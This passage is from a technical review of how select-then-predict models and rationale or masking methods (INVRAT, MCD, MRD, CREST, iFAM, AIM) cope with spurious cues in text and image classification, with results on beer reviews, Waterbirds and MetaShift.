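With more training data, explanations tended to make the models worse instead of better. On sentence pairs, they made most models worse on the hard subset, though BART-large was an exception. Both T5 models did worse on HANS at every amount of data, though T5-large improved on another measure. On the multiple-choice questions, explanations generally helped the large versions of BART and GPT-2, while the other models tended to get worse with the full training set. Most of the gains on these questions were no bigger than the standard error. Ross and colleagues suggest that there is less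 to correct in the questions, because their training data contain only 43 suspicious words, compared with 3,496 suspicious features in the sentence pairs.

The effect also depended on the kind of explanation. After training on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, BART-large's accuracy on the hard subset rose by 2.2 points with explanations of why the right answer is right, but fell by 3.7 points with explanations of why the other answers are wrong.

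Larger models in the same family usually gained more from explanations, so these results may not carry over to models with billions of parameters. Researchers also disagree about small models. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) cites a paper by Ludan and colleagues titled *Explanation-based finetuning makes models more robust to spurious cues*.

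Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) asked such models to predict students' grades from their habits. Without solved examples, some models relied less on hours of study as their reasoning got longer, and more on sleep and stress, which had little to do with the grades. Giving the models 8 or 16 solved examples reduced the problem. Longer reasoning evidently does not prevent models from using irrelevant features that remain in the input.

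### Answering from the explanation alone

A predictor that receives only a free-text rationale is closer to a select-then-predict model. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) gives a reason to hope that it would resist spurious cues. In the sentence pairs that T5 and BART later trained on, the second sentence often gives away the label by itself. Camburu trained one network to predict the label from the second sentence alone and another to write the explanation from it. On 100 test cases, the first network got 66 labels right, but the second network's explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100 for correctness. This suggests that models can rarely write a correct explanation from the cues they use to guess a label.

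However, the predictor can use any explanation that reveals the label, even an incorrect one, and human explanations in e-SNLI nearly always reveal it. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) note in *NILE* that explanations for different labels tend to follow different templates, so the predictor can recognise the writer's chosen label from the form of the sentence. If the writer chose that label because of the word "sleeping", the cue determines the answer, as it would with a dominant selector, even if the explanation never mentions sleep.

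Kumar and Talukdar's system writes an explanation for each possible label and then chooses a label. In one version, the part that chooses receives only the explanations. It can't learn to pick "contradiction" just because there is an explanation for that label, since the system always writes one.

Camburu's tests on new domains used a model that reads both sentences, predicts the label and then explains it. *e-SNLI* (2018) reports the same experiment. Camburu tested the model that answers from explanations alone only on sentence pairs from its training domain, where it scored 81.71%, compared with 84.01% for a model that gave only labels.

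| | SICK-E | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 53.27 | 57.00 |
| Answers, then explains | 53.54 | 57.16 |

Gains of 0.27 and 0.16 points are smaller than the variation between seeds, and Camburu draws no conclusion about usefulness from them. The explanations transferred much worse. Among the first 100 examples, Camburu judged the explanations that came with correct answers, and found about 31% of them correct on SICK-E, which resembles the training data, but only about 2% on MultiNLI, which covers many genres. A system that had to answer from explanations like these would probably do badly.

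### Testing a broken cue directly

Few, if any, tests published in 2025 and 2026 seem to compare select-then-predict and full-text models on a cue that stops holding. Recent work on such cues mostly changes how models are trained instead. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) planted spurious features in the training data and removed them from the test data. Its method of training with explanations did better than training without them on all three datasets. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) used a harder test, reversing the cue at test time, and improved accuracy by choosing which pairs of equally good answers to train on. Neither result shows what would happen if the model received less of the text.

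The beer reviews would allow a direct comparison:

1. Train a select-then-predict model and a full-text model of the same size on reviews in which the smell and appearance ratings agree.
2. Test both on three groups of new reviews: some in which the ratings agree, some that don't mention smell, and some in which the ratings disagree.
3. Compare how much accuracy each model loses between the first group and the third. The second group shows how much of this loss comes from the cue's absence and how much from its pointing the wrong way.
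4. Count how often the selector keeps a remark about smell.
5. Where it drops the remark, reverse the remark's meaning and run the whole system again. If the answer changes, the smell still affects the decision through the choice of other words.

The test should also include models trained on reviews in which smell and appearance ratings are unrelated. Liu and colleagues showed that a selector can create misleading patterns from clean data, so without this control a tester might attribute errors to the smell when the selection caused them.

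## Steering the selection away from spurious cues

If a selector keeps a spurious cue, hiding the rest of the text can make the model less robust, because the hidden text may contain evidence that would have outweighed the cue.

Suppose half the reviews in an invented set of beer reviews have a positive label for appearance and half have a negative one. Each review remarks on colour, foam and smell. The remarks about colour and foam are real reasons for the label, and each agrees with it in 85% of reviews. The remark about smell is a spurious cue, but it agrees with the label in 95% of the training reviews. Given the label, each remark's errors are independent of the others'. In later reviews, the cue reverses and agrees with the label only 5% of the time.

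| What the predictor receives | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the cue reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 95% | 5% |
| Colour | 85% | 85% |
| Smell and colour | 95% | 5% |
| Colour and foam | 85% | 85% |
| All three | 96.5% | 73.5% |

If the selector may keep only one remark, it keeps the one about smell, and accuracy later falls from 95% to 5%. Allowing it two remarks doesn't help, because smell outweighs colour whenever they disagree. The full-text model relies on smell too, but colour and foam together outweigh it when they agree (odds of about 32 to 1, against 19 to 1 for smell). If the reviews mentioned only colour and smell, the full-text model would fail just as badly as the selector.

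### What the usual criterion rewards

The standard aim in training a selector is *maximum mutual information*. Within a length limit, the selector should find the rationale Z that reveals most about the label Y:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before reading anything, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the rationale. In the example, H(Y) is 1 bit, of which the smell remark removes 0.71 bits and the colour remark 0.39, so the smell remark scores higher on the criterion. Ordinary joint training also favours it, because the lowest average log loss any predictor can reach on a rationale is H(Y | Z).

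The formula depends only on how the rationale and the label are associated in the training data, not on why they are associated or whether the association holds in other data.

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a real beer review labelled positive for smell. The review has separate passages on smell, palate and the beer overall. All three tend to be favourable when the smell rating is high, but only one is about smell. Smell is related to palate and partly determines the overall verdict. Selecting by mutual information may therefore pick any of the three passages, depending on the statistics of the training data.

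### Keeping what stays stable

Chang and colleagues add a requirement to the criterion. They divide the training data into *environments*, such as different brands of beer, and ask for a rationale whose link to the label is the same in all of them:

maximise I(Y; Z), subject to H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z)

Here E is the environment. The condition means that someone who has read the rationale learns nothing more about the label from being told the brand.

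In their numerical example, a smell remark and an overall verdict each predict the smell rating 90% of the time, so mutual information can't distinguish them. For a second brand, smell remarks are favourable 60% of the time instead of 50%. A favourable smell remark still means a 90% chance of a positive smell rating, but a favourable verdict means a 92.6% chance, because positive ratings are more common for this brand. The verdict is ruled out because its link to the smell rating changes between brands.

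The method, called INVRAT, uses three networks. One predictor receives only the rationale, and another receives the rationale and the environment. The selector tries to minimise

loss without E + λ · h(loss without E − loss with E)

where h is an increasing function and λ sets its weight. If knowing the environment improves the predictions, the selector pays a penalty. The environment labels are needed only in training.

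This works only if the real cause has the same link to the label in every environment and the spurious cue does not. Chang and colleagues prove that, under a particular model of how the text and label arise, selecting the real cause gives the lowest loss in the worst possible test environment.

They also ran one of the few direct tests with a reversed cue. They added commas and full stops to IMDB film reviews so that the added mark matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other. In the test reviews, it matched 10% or 30% of the time. The 2016 model selected the added marks in 78.2% of test reviews and scored 72.3% accuracy. INVRAT never selected them and scored 87.1%.

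This is strong evidence that a selector can learn to drop a cue when differences between environments reveal that it is spurious. The conditions were favourable, though, because the cue's strength differed sharply between the two environments, and Chang and colleagues chose the training settings using validation reviews in which the marks were uninformative. They also didn't test a full-text model, so the result doesn't show whether selecting text was better than reading all of it.

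On the beer reviews, they trained on the half of the data in which the ratings were most closely correlated and measured accuracy on reviews from the other half. The table gives results for 20-word rationales, where F1 measures agreement with human highlights. 3PLAYER is an earlier design that penalises the selector if another network can predict the label from the discarded words.

| | Appearance: accuracy | Appearance: agreement | Smell: accuracy | Smell: agreement | Palate: accuracy | Palate: agreement |
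|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | 77.7 | 12.3 | 78.9 | 34.3 | 77.1 | 21.6 |
| 3PLAYER | 82.6 | 14.5 | 83.0 | 35.8 | 79.8 | 22.6 |
| INVRAT | 81.3 | 53.5 | 81.9 | 42.6 | 80.5 | 48.0 |

INVRAT's agreement on appearance was 39 points higher than 3PLAYER's, yet its accuracy was slightly lower. Much better rationales by human standards did not make the predictions much more robust to weaker correlations. (The accuracies are also a little optimistic, because the same reviews determined which version of each model to report.)

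The main practical difficulty is finding environments. In *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a useful split requires strong prior knowledge of how the cues relate to the real reasons, and deals only with cues chosen in advance. For example, splitting the beer reviews by brand would not expose remarks about smell as a spurious cue if they went with appearance equally often for every brand.

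### Looking at the discarded text

Liu and colleagues propose a criterion that needs no environments, *minimum conditional dependence* (MCD). Once the rationale is known, the discarded text should reveal nothing more about the label. If X is the full text, this means

P(Y | Z) = P(Y | X)

and the selector minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sides, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Liu and colleagues assume that the label has no causal effect on the text. They then prove that the condition holds exactly when the rationale contains all the direct causes of the label. The condition doesn't stop the rationale from containing a cue as well, so the length penalty has to remove it.

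With ideal predictors, MCD ranks rationales in the same order as maximum mutual information, because its divergence, averaged over the data, equals H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X), and the selector's choice does not affect H(Y | X). Any advantage must therefore come from the training itself. One likely source is that MCD's predictor also trains on full texts, so it learns from passages the selector has not yet tried.

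A successor, introduced by Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, does change the ranking. *Maximum remaining discrepancy* (MRD) looks only at the text left over when the rationale is removed, and maximises

divergence between P(Y | X) and P(Y | X without Z)

The selector should extract the part of the input whose removal would hurt the prediction most. An example that both papers use shows how this criterion differs. A good brand makes a favourable smell remark 90% likely and a favourable taste remark 90% likely, and a bad brand makes each 10% likely. The smell remark matches the smell label 90% of the time. The taste remark has no effect on the label, but it matches the label 75.6% of the time because the brand influences both. The scores below, in bits, are calculated from these probabilities.

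| What the selector keeps | Mutual information | Remaining discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 0 | 0 |
| Taste remark | .20 | 0 |
| Smell remark | .53 | .33 |

Both criteria rank the smell remark highest. But under mutual information, a selector that starts with neutral words can raise its score by moving to taste remarks, and it may get stuck there if the predictor adapts to them. Under MRD, moving to taste doesn't raise the score, because the smell remark stays in the unselected text. Penalties for spurious cues could in principle have the same effect, but Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty weight is hard to set. If it is too low, the cue still scores higher than neutral words, and if it is too high, it obscures the difference between neutral words and real reasons.

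MRD has a corresponding weakness with repetition. If a reviewer praises the smell in two equivalent sentences, removing either one barely changes the prediction, so the selector gets a clear reward only for selecting both.

The evidence for both methods is mostly that their selections agree with human highlights. The table shows F1 on the original, correlated beer reviews when the selector kept about 10% of the text.

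| | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model, figures in the 2023 paper | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| 2016 model, figures in the 2024 paper | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
| INVRAT | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| MCD | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| MRD | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

The 2016 model's scores on appearance and palate more than doubled between the two papers. The 2023 figures came from another group's experiments, so the difference probably comes from the implementation. Against the newer figures, MCD's lead shrinks from 40 points to 4 on appearance and from 29 to less than 1 on palate. INVRAT's figures came from the same group, and nobody reran it for these comparisons, so its low scores may be equally unreliable. MRD's improvement over MCD on palate is more convincing.

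Liu and colleagues argue that agreement with human highlights is a good measure of whether a rationale is causal, because annotators base the label on the causal text, but agreement does not measure robustness. At the same rationale length, MCD's agreement on smell was 13.7 points higher than the best earlier method's, but its accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 87.7% for a rival with much lower agreement. The MRD results include no accuracy figures. MRD's predictor trains on full texts and on the text left after the rationale is removed, never on rationales alone, so a developer who wanted to guarantee that the predictor uses only the selected words would have to train a new one on those words, as FRESH does.

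MCD and MRD would not help with the invented reviews at the start of this section. Both criteria assume that a cue is connected to the label only through the real reasons, so it can't add information about the label once those reasons are known. In the invented reviews, smell predicts the label better than colour and foam do, so both criteria would keep it. The assumption also fails when an experimenter plants punctuation to match the label, because the label then affects the text.

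### Necessary and sufficient words

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, score each selected word by a causal measure, the probability that the label follows when the word is in the rationale and would not follow if the word were left out. They call this the word's *conditional probability of necessity and sufficiency*.

Nobody can observe the same review both with and without a word in its rationale, so the probability has to be estimated. Zhang and colleagues use two assumptions from causal inference. One is *consistency*, which means that setting a selection by hand would give the same label as observing that selection. The other is *ignorability*, which here means that the text contains everything that affects both the selection and the label. These are enough for a lower bound:

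score of word j = max[0, P(y | rationale) − P(y | rationale without word j)]

With a third assumption, *monotonicity*, the difference gives the exact probability. Monotonicity requires that a wrong selection can never turn a wrong label into the right one.

Suppose a predictor gives the positive label a probability of .93 for "lovely amber", .60 for "amber" alone and .90 for "lovely" alone. Each word's score is the drop in probability when it is removed, so "lovely" scores .33 and "amber" scores .03. Training adds a reward for high scores to the usual penalties for errors and length. To save time, training scores only a random sample of the selected words, equal to 5% of the text's length. Zhang and colleagues still consider the method too slow for long texts.

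The method's weakness is that both probabilities come from the predictor. A cue that the model relies on gets a high score, as it does with FRESH's importance scores, so the method can reward the cue it is meant to exclude.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by planting a comma or full stop that matched the label in 80% of the training and validation reviews. They measured accuracy on test reviews without planted marks, so the cue was absent rather than reversed.

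| | Smell: accuracy | Smell: planted marks kept | Palate: accuracy | Palate: planted marks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | 79.0 | 97.4% | 72.0 | 55.7% |
| VIB | 80.2 | 97.6% | 75.2 | 23.2% |
| INVRAT | 84.0 | 40.3% | 76.5 | 7.2% |
| Necessity and sufficiency | 85.0 | 37.9% | 73.0 | 3.0% |

The fairest comparison is with VIB, because the two methods share a length penalty and differ mainly in the causal reward. On smell, the new method was 4.8 points more accurate than VIB and kept far fewer planted marks, but it was only slightly better than INVRAT.

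On palate, the new method kept the fewest planted marks but was less accurate than both VIB and INVRAT, so a developer can't infer better accuracy from a rationale with fewer planted marks. The differences in accuracy are about as large as the variation between runs, so they aren't evidence that dropping the marks lowered accuracy.

### Guidance from people

People know that a beer's smell should not affect how they judge its appearance, and their highlights can teach this to a model. But highlights can also make a selector more likely to choose inserted sentences that resemble the question, as happened in the tests with inserted text.

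Much of the research on highlights gives the model the full text and trains it to attend to the words people marked, adding a penalty when its attention weights depart from those words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tried this with four small language models and found that it could improve classification in a new domain, but not consistently across tasks and models.

An improvement doesn't prove that the content of the highlights mattered. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a control that they say earlier work had not explored. They steered attention towards as many randomly chosen words as there were highlighted ones, avoiding the highlighted words where possible. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, to classify sentiment, hate speech and political stance, and tested them on familiar and new domains.

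Steering models toward random words often helped about as much as steering them toward words that people had highlighted. The improvements were largest with 100 or 200 training examples, and Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the extra penalty acts as noise that makes memorising harder. To check, they trained models on shuffled labels, which a model can fit only by memorising. The ordinary models began to overfit after about 70 to 100 steps, but the steered models did not, and their learning curves looked much the same whether the words were chosen by people or at random.

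The exception was a strong spurious cue. In some of 500 film reviews, Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation to exclamation marks if the review was positive and question marks if it was negative. They reversed this pattern in the test reviews. The table shows macro F1 on the reversed reviews, with attention mismatch measured by squared error for BERT and absolute error for DeBERTa.

| Training reviews with the cue | BERT, no steering | BERT, random words | BERT, highlights | DeBERTa, no steering | DeBERTa, random words | DeBERTa, highlights |
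|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | .07 | .09 | .27 | .51 | .52 | .73 |
| 50% | .00 | .00 | .07 | .16 | .21 | .30 |
| 75% | .00 | .00 | .01 | .05 | .20 | .37 |

The random words never included the planted marks, so the highlights must have done more than steer the models away from punctuation. But most of these scores are still well below chance, so the steered models usually followed the cue. Highlights helped BERT more when the cue was absent. When 75% of the training reviews contained the cue, BERT scored .83 on unaltered reviews with highlights, .57 with random words and .55 without steering. The advantage also depended on the penalty. With a penalty that compares only the order of the attention weights, DeBERTa scored .74 with random words and .71 with highlights in the 25% condition.

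SHAP scores did not move towards the highlighted words, even when attention did. Either steering changed the models' decisions only slightly, or SHAP did not detect the change. Experiments that train a selector on highlights should include the same random control, since part of any improvement may come from noise.

### Training on edited texts

Another way to weaken a cue is to train the model on pairs of texts in which the real reason for the label changes and the cue stays the same. One text in each pair is an edited version of the other, called a *counterfactual*. For example, "Pours a lovely amber, smells stale" has a positive label for appearance, and "Pours a murky brown, smells stale" has a negative one. Because "stale" appears under both labels, it can't help the model tell them apart.

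Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *CREST*, produce these edits automatically and use them to train a select-then-predict model:

1. A SPECTRA selector marks the words that matter most for the current label.
2. A T5 model receives the text with those words blanked out, together with a different label, and fills the gaps to fit it.
3. A new selector and predictor train on the original and the edited texts, with a penalty if the selector's masks for the two versions disagree.

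Treviso and colleagues report that training on these edits improved robustness more than training on human-written edits, both in new domains and on texts with small changes that reverse the label. These results are stronger evidence about robustness than agreement with highlights is.

The method depends on the selector in step 1 marking the right words. If it marked "smells stale", the T5 model would rewrite the smell, attach the opposite label for appearance and leave "lovely amber" in place. A model trained on that pair would then learn the spurious cue. Treviso and colleagues checked the edits of film reviews with a separate classifier. It assigned the intended label to 75.8% of them when the selector marked 30% of the words and to 93.2% when it marked 50%, compared with 93.4% of edits written by people. But a classifier that relied on the same cue would also assign the intended label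 to the wrong edits. In a small study, human raters found CREST's edits less valid and less natural than the ones people wrote.

### When the data cannot tell

All of these methods need something that separates the cue from the real reason. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) consider what happens when the data contain nothing that separates them. Their argument is about explaining scientific models, but it applies equally to training a selector.

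In one case that testing caught, networks trained to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that show left and right, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

Suppose the cue is how patients lie or stand for the image, and it tracks the diagnosis exactly as signs of the disease do in every available image. A model that uses position and one that uses signs of the disease would then make the same predictions on all of these images, so testing could not tell them apart. Adding images from another hospital would reveal the difference only if the cue no longer tracked the diagnosis there.

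The same reasoning limits the selection criteria. If the smell remark and the appearance remark always agree, swapping them changes none of the probabilities in the formulas for mutual information, INVRAT, MCD or MRD, so the formulas must give both the same score. The problem is worse if a cue predicts the label better than the real reason does, and equally well in every environment, because the criteria would then rank the cue above the real reason.

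A single ill patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two X-ray models. Since the data contains no such patient, Oh and Jin argue that someone has to create the case. A researcher could add signs of disease to an image without changing the position, or find a ward that positions every patient the same way. Either approach requires knowledge from outside the data about what counts as disease or where the correlation will break.

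Language models may be able to supply some of this knowledge. In *UNMASK*, a language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task does not logically require. It writes each pattern as a small program that returns true or false for a text. A second language model then edits texts to test whether the pattern changes the classifier's answer. This method can find cues that no developer thought of, but the first model could be wrong that a pattern is irrelevant.

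A brewer could easily create the deciding case for the beer reviews by adding a flavourless, odourless colouring to half of a batch and asking people to review both halves. Any difference in the appearance ratings would then come from how the beer looks, since its smell would be the same.

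## Restricting image classifiers to selected regions

With photographs, it is even easier to create a case that tests whether a classifier relies on a background cue or on the object that determines the label. A researcher can cut a bird out of one picture and paste it onto another background, which changes the cue but keeps the bird.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of composite images of birds on water or land backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training birds of each kind appear on the matching background. The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background a model classifies worst. The hardest groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so the measure tests how well a model classifies birds when the background is misleading.

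### Hiding the background before the patches mix

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, built a select-then-predict model for images called iFAM. The conference ICPR accepted the work as an oral presentation in 2026 under a new title, *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, according to Aniraj, in *iFAM (cub-k8) Model Checkpoint*. Both the selector and the predictor are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them like tokens. In most experiments, both start from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. The system works like this:

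1. The selector reads the whole image and assigns each patch to one of K object parts or to the background. It learns the parts from the image labels, with extra training terms that shape them. One of these terms assumes that the background usually lies near the edges of the image.
2. Software merges the parts into one mask, with a one for every object patch and a zero for every background patch.
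3. The predictor classifies the image using only the patches marked with a one.
4. The predictor's errors train both networks, with the gradient of the selector's soft assignments standing in for that of the binary mask.

The masking happens inside the predictor's attention formula:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√D + M) V

QKᵀ/√D holds the ordinary attention scores between patches, and V holds the information they pass on. M is −∞ wherever either patch is masked and 0 elsewhere. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero, so a background patch contributes nothing in any layer.

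Many earlier methods run the full image through the network and only then apply the mask, by averaging the final vectors of the selected patches. By then, the vector for a patch on the wing may contain information about the water behind it. Attention heatmaps for text are misleading for the same reason.

Experiments with human-drawn outlines show how much the timing of masking matters. Aniraj and colleagues trained models to recognise 200 bird species in ordinary photographs, then tested them on the same birds against artificial backgrounds. A fine-tuned model scored 74.8% with the outlines applied late and 88.8% with them applied to the input. The same team's earlier *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) found that early masking improved accuracy on changed backgrounds, compared with no masking, for every network it tested. Its results also suggest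 that vision transformers tolerate masked images better than convolutional networks, an older design that combines neighbouring pixels layer by layer.

A soft mask gives no exclusion guarantee even when it comes early. Suppose an image has 196 patches, 60 of them on the object, and the mask gives each of the other 136 a twentieth of an object patch's weight. If the patches are otherwise equally relevant, the background still gets

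136 × .05 / (60 + 136 × .05) = 10%

of the attention, and this happens in every layer.

### How much selection adds

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and MetaShift, and ordinary accuracy on the 200 species with artificial backgrounds. MetaShift contains real photographs of cats and dogs. In the training photographs, the dogs are mostly outdoors and the cats mostly indoors, but every test photograph has an indoor background. "Frozen" means DINOv2's weights stayed fixed during training.

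| | Waterbirds | MetaShift | 200 species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, frozen | 88.5 | 72.6 | 76.6 |
| Full image, fine-tuned | 95.8 | 76.8 | 68.4 |
| Late masking with learned parts, best K | 87.4 | 83.6 | 76.8 |
| iFAM, one part | 95.8 | 86.9 | 84.2 |
| iFAM, best K | 97.0 | 88.6 | 86.2 |
| Early masking with human outlines | 97.2 | – | 88.8 |

Aniraj and colleagues' fine-tuned full-image model reached 95.8% accuracy on Waterbirds. Selecting regions raised this by only 1.2 points, to 97.0%, and iFAM with one part gave no improvement. Aniraj and colleagues describe the result as halving the error, from 94.0% accuracy to 97.0%, but most of the progress on this benchmark came from better pretraining.

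The other two datasets give much stronger support. On the 200 species, iFAM beat the better full-image model by almost ten points, and the result was nearly the same with 4, 8 or 16 parts. Fine-tuning on full images improved accuracy on ordinary photographs but lowered it on artificial backgrounds, probably because the model learned more about the backgrounds. On MetaShift, the gain was nearly 12 points with four parts but only two points with eight. One of the eight parts mostly covered indoor furnishings, and removing it raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%. A developer could find such a part by looking at a few images, but Aniraj and colleagues measured how removing each part changed worst-group accuracy, which requires labelled groups.

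A larger test used models trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes. It compared accuracy on images given a new background from the same class with accuracy on images given one from a random class. The difference was 6.0 points for a full-image model the same size as iFAM and 2.4 points for iFAM.

Aniraj and colleagues also removed or changed one component at a time, starting from iFAM with four parts:

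| | 200 species | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 86.1 | 88.6 |
| Soft instead of hard masks | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| One stage, with late masking | 76.0 | 75.5 |
| One part, without the shaping terms | 80.2 | 79.1 |
| Parts dropped 10% of the time in training, not 30% | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| No parts dropped in training | 85.4 | 86.0 |

The separate predictor clearly matters, since removing it lowers scores by 10 to 13 points. The evidence for hard masks is weaker. Soft masks reduced performance on new backgrounds by 0.4 and 2.3 points, which Aniraj and colleagues describe as significant. On MetaShift, scores moved by four points between dropping no parts and dropping 10% of them, so a 2.3-point loss could be chance. The selector's soft assignments are already close to zero or one, which probably explains why rounding them changes so little. Most of the accuracy may not depend on hard masks,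 though the guarantee requires them.

### What the mask can still pass on

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that a mask's shape alone can leak the class, and *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that an object's outline helps predict what the object is. Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge this risk for jointly trained selectors but report no test for it in iFAM.

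A duck's silhouette is a fair reason to call it a waterbird, so signaling the silhouette to the predictor would harm the explanation more than robustness. It would be worse if the selector encoded the background, for instance by adding a few patches whenever it detects water. The results with swapped backgrounds are evidence against this, because a predictor that relied on such a code would misclassify waterbirds on land.

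The background does affect the mask, however. On the artificial backgrounds, the selector often assigned background objects to parts of the bird. Aniraj and colleagues reduced these errors by removing patches whose features were unusually far from those typical of their assigned part. With 16 parts, this raised accuracy on the 200 species from 86.2% to 87.3%.

### An outside test

In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) retrained iFAM on five benchmarks using its published code. The table compares the retrained iFAM with a frozen DINOv2 model of the same size that uses the full image. Spawrious contains images of dog breeds in changing locations, and MetaShift Animals contains images of eight kinds of animal, each photographed in different contexts for training and testing.

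| | Measure | Full image | iFAM, 4 parts | iFAM, 8 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 84.0 | 96.0 | 96.1 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | Worst group | 68.2 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| MetaShift Animals | Worst class | 70.3 | 68.8 | 63.5 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | Accuracy | 78.8 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | Accuracy | 73.4 | 86.1 | 86.0 |

iFAM did better on four benchmarks and worse on MetaShift Animals. Some of the improvement may come from fine-tuning, which the full-image model did not get. The scores for cats and dogs are far below the 88.6% in the original paper, but the two papers describe the test backgrounds differently, so they may not have used the same photographs.

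Rammohan and colleagues also propose a simpler selector, which needs no training on the task. A small pretrained transformer processes the image, and software cuts out two squares where the transformer's attention is highest. A larger frozen network processes each square, and a simple classifier predicts the label from the outputs. Because the selector isn't trained on the labels, it can't learn to encode them in its choice of squares. The squares have fixed sizes, so they don't reveal the object's outline either.

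With the largest DINOv2 network, these crops raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.8% to 95.3%. But always cropping the middle of the image gave 94.9%, because the birds are usually there. This makes Waterbirds an easy test for any selector, and especially for one like iFAM that assumes the background is near the edges. On the 580 test birds closest to the centre, iFAM's worst-group accuracy was 96.6%, compared with 92.3% on the 580 furthest from it. (Rammohan and colleagues emphasise a larger drop, from 100% to 81.8%, but it compares groups of only 58 images, in which the rarer combinations have fewer than 20.)

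How the crop was selected mattered more than cropping itself. With a single crop selected by Grad-CAM, a gradient-based importance map, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.9%, about 30 points lower than with the full image. With a crop selected by the small transformer's attention, it was 94.4%. As with FRESH, importance scores may pick out the cue itself.

### Masking features instead of pixels

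AIM (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) learns its masks from image labels alone and applies them inside a convolutional network. The network produces grids of features at several levels of detail. At each chosen level, a small extra network marks positions to keep, and the classifier receives only the features at those positions. On the bird datasets, a penalty gradually shrinks the share of positions kept towards 25% or 35%.

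The design prevents features at discarded positions from reaching the classifier. Discarded pixels can still influence the decision, because each feature combines information from a surrounding area of the image. Alshami and colleagues describe the masks as showing what causes the decision, but this is true only of positions in the feature grid.

The tests of AIM used Waterbirds and a version of it in which every training bird has the matching background. The table also gives the share of a Grad-CAM map that falls on the bird, as a measure of which part of the image the model uses. Both AIM models kept about 35% of positions.

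| | 95% matching: worst group | 95% matching: share on bird | 100% matching: worst group | 100% matching: share on bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.6 | 68.3 | 39.6 | 57.2 |
| AIM, masks at two levels | 92.3 | 71.7 | 78.1 | 68.5 |
| AIM, masks at three levels | 90.7 | 63.0 | 77.1 | 57.2 |

These improvements are large, and on TravelingBirds, another dataset with misleading backgrounds, accuracy rose from 59.5% to as much as 77.4%. Their cause is less certain. With masks at three levels, worst-group accuracy on the harder version nearly doubled, but the share of the Grad-CAM heatmap on the bird stayed the same. Either Grad-CAM failed to detect a change in what the model used, or much of the gain came from something other than a greater focus on the bird. AIM also adds a second pathway through the network and extra training losses, which could have helped.

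With 100% matching between bird and background, a model can fit the labels using either one, so AIM's preference for the bird must come from something other than the labels, such as the network's pretraining or the pressure to keep the selected area small.

### Learning to name a sufficient subset

*Sufficient subset training*, from Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, doesn't restrict the prediction at all. One network reads the full image and outputs both a label and a score for every input feature. Features that score at least .5 form the explanation. During training, the network makes a second prediction with those features unchanged and the others altered, and it minimises

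loss = error on the label + λ · (failure to repeat its own answer) + ξ · (size of the subset)

where λ and ξ are weights. The other features can take a fixed value, random values or values chosen by an attack to change the answer.

The training encourages sufficiency but doesn't guarantee it. On ImageNet, the subsets contained 0.46% of the input on average. They preserved the answer for 80.9% of test images under attacks that could change each unselected value by at most 0.12. Accuracy on the labels fell by 4.7 points. On handwritten digits, the subsets preserved 99.3% of answers, and accuracy rose slightly.

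Bassan and colleagues' main experiments don't include misleading backgrounds, and the sufficiency scores can't replace such a test. Replacing a lake with a forest changes pixels far more than these attacks can. A model that recognises waterbirds by the lake could also satisfy the training objective perfectly by selecting a few pixels of water as its sufficient subset.

### Why images may be easier than text

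In these benchmarks, a selector can do well by finding the main object, regardless of the labels. General-purpose pretraining already provides much of this ability. Rammohan and colleagues found that the smallest DINOv2 network placed 82% of its attention inside a box around the bird in Waterbirds. Of two small transformers with the same design and training images, the one trained without labels placed 69% of its attention inside the box, compared with 39% for the one trained with labels.

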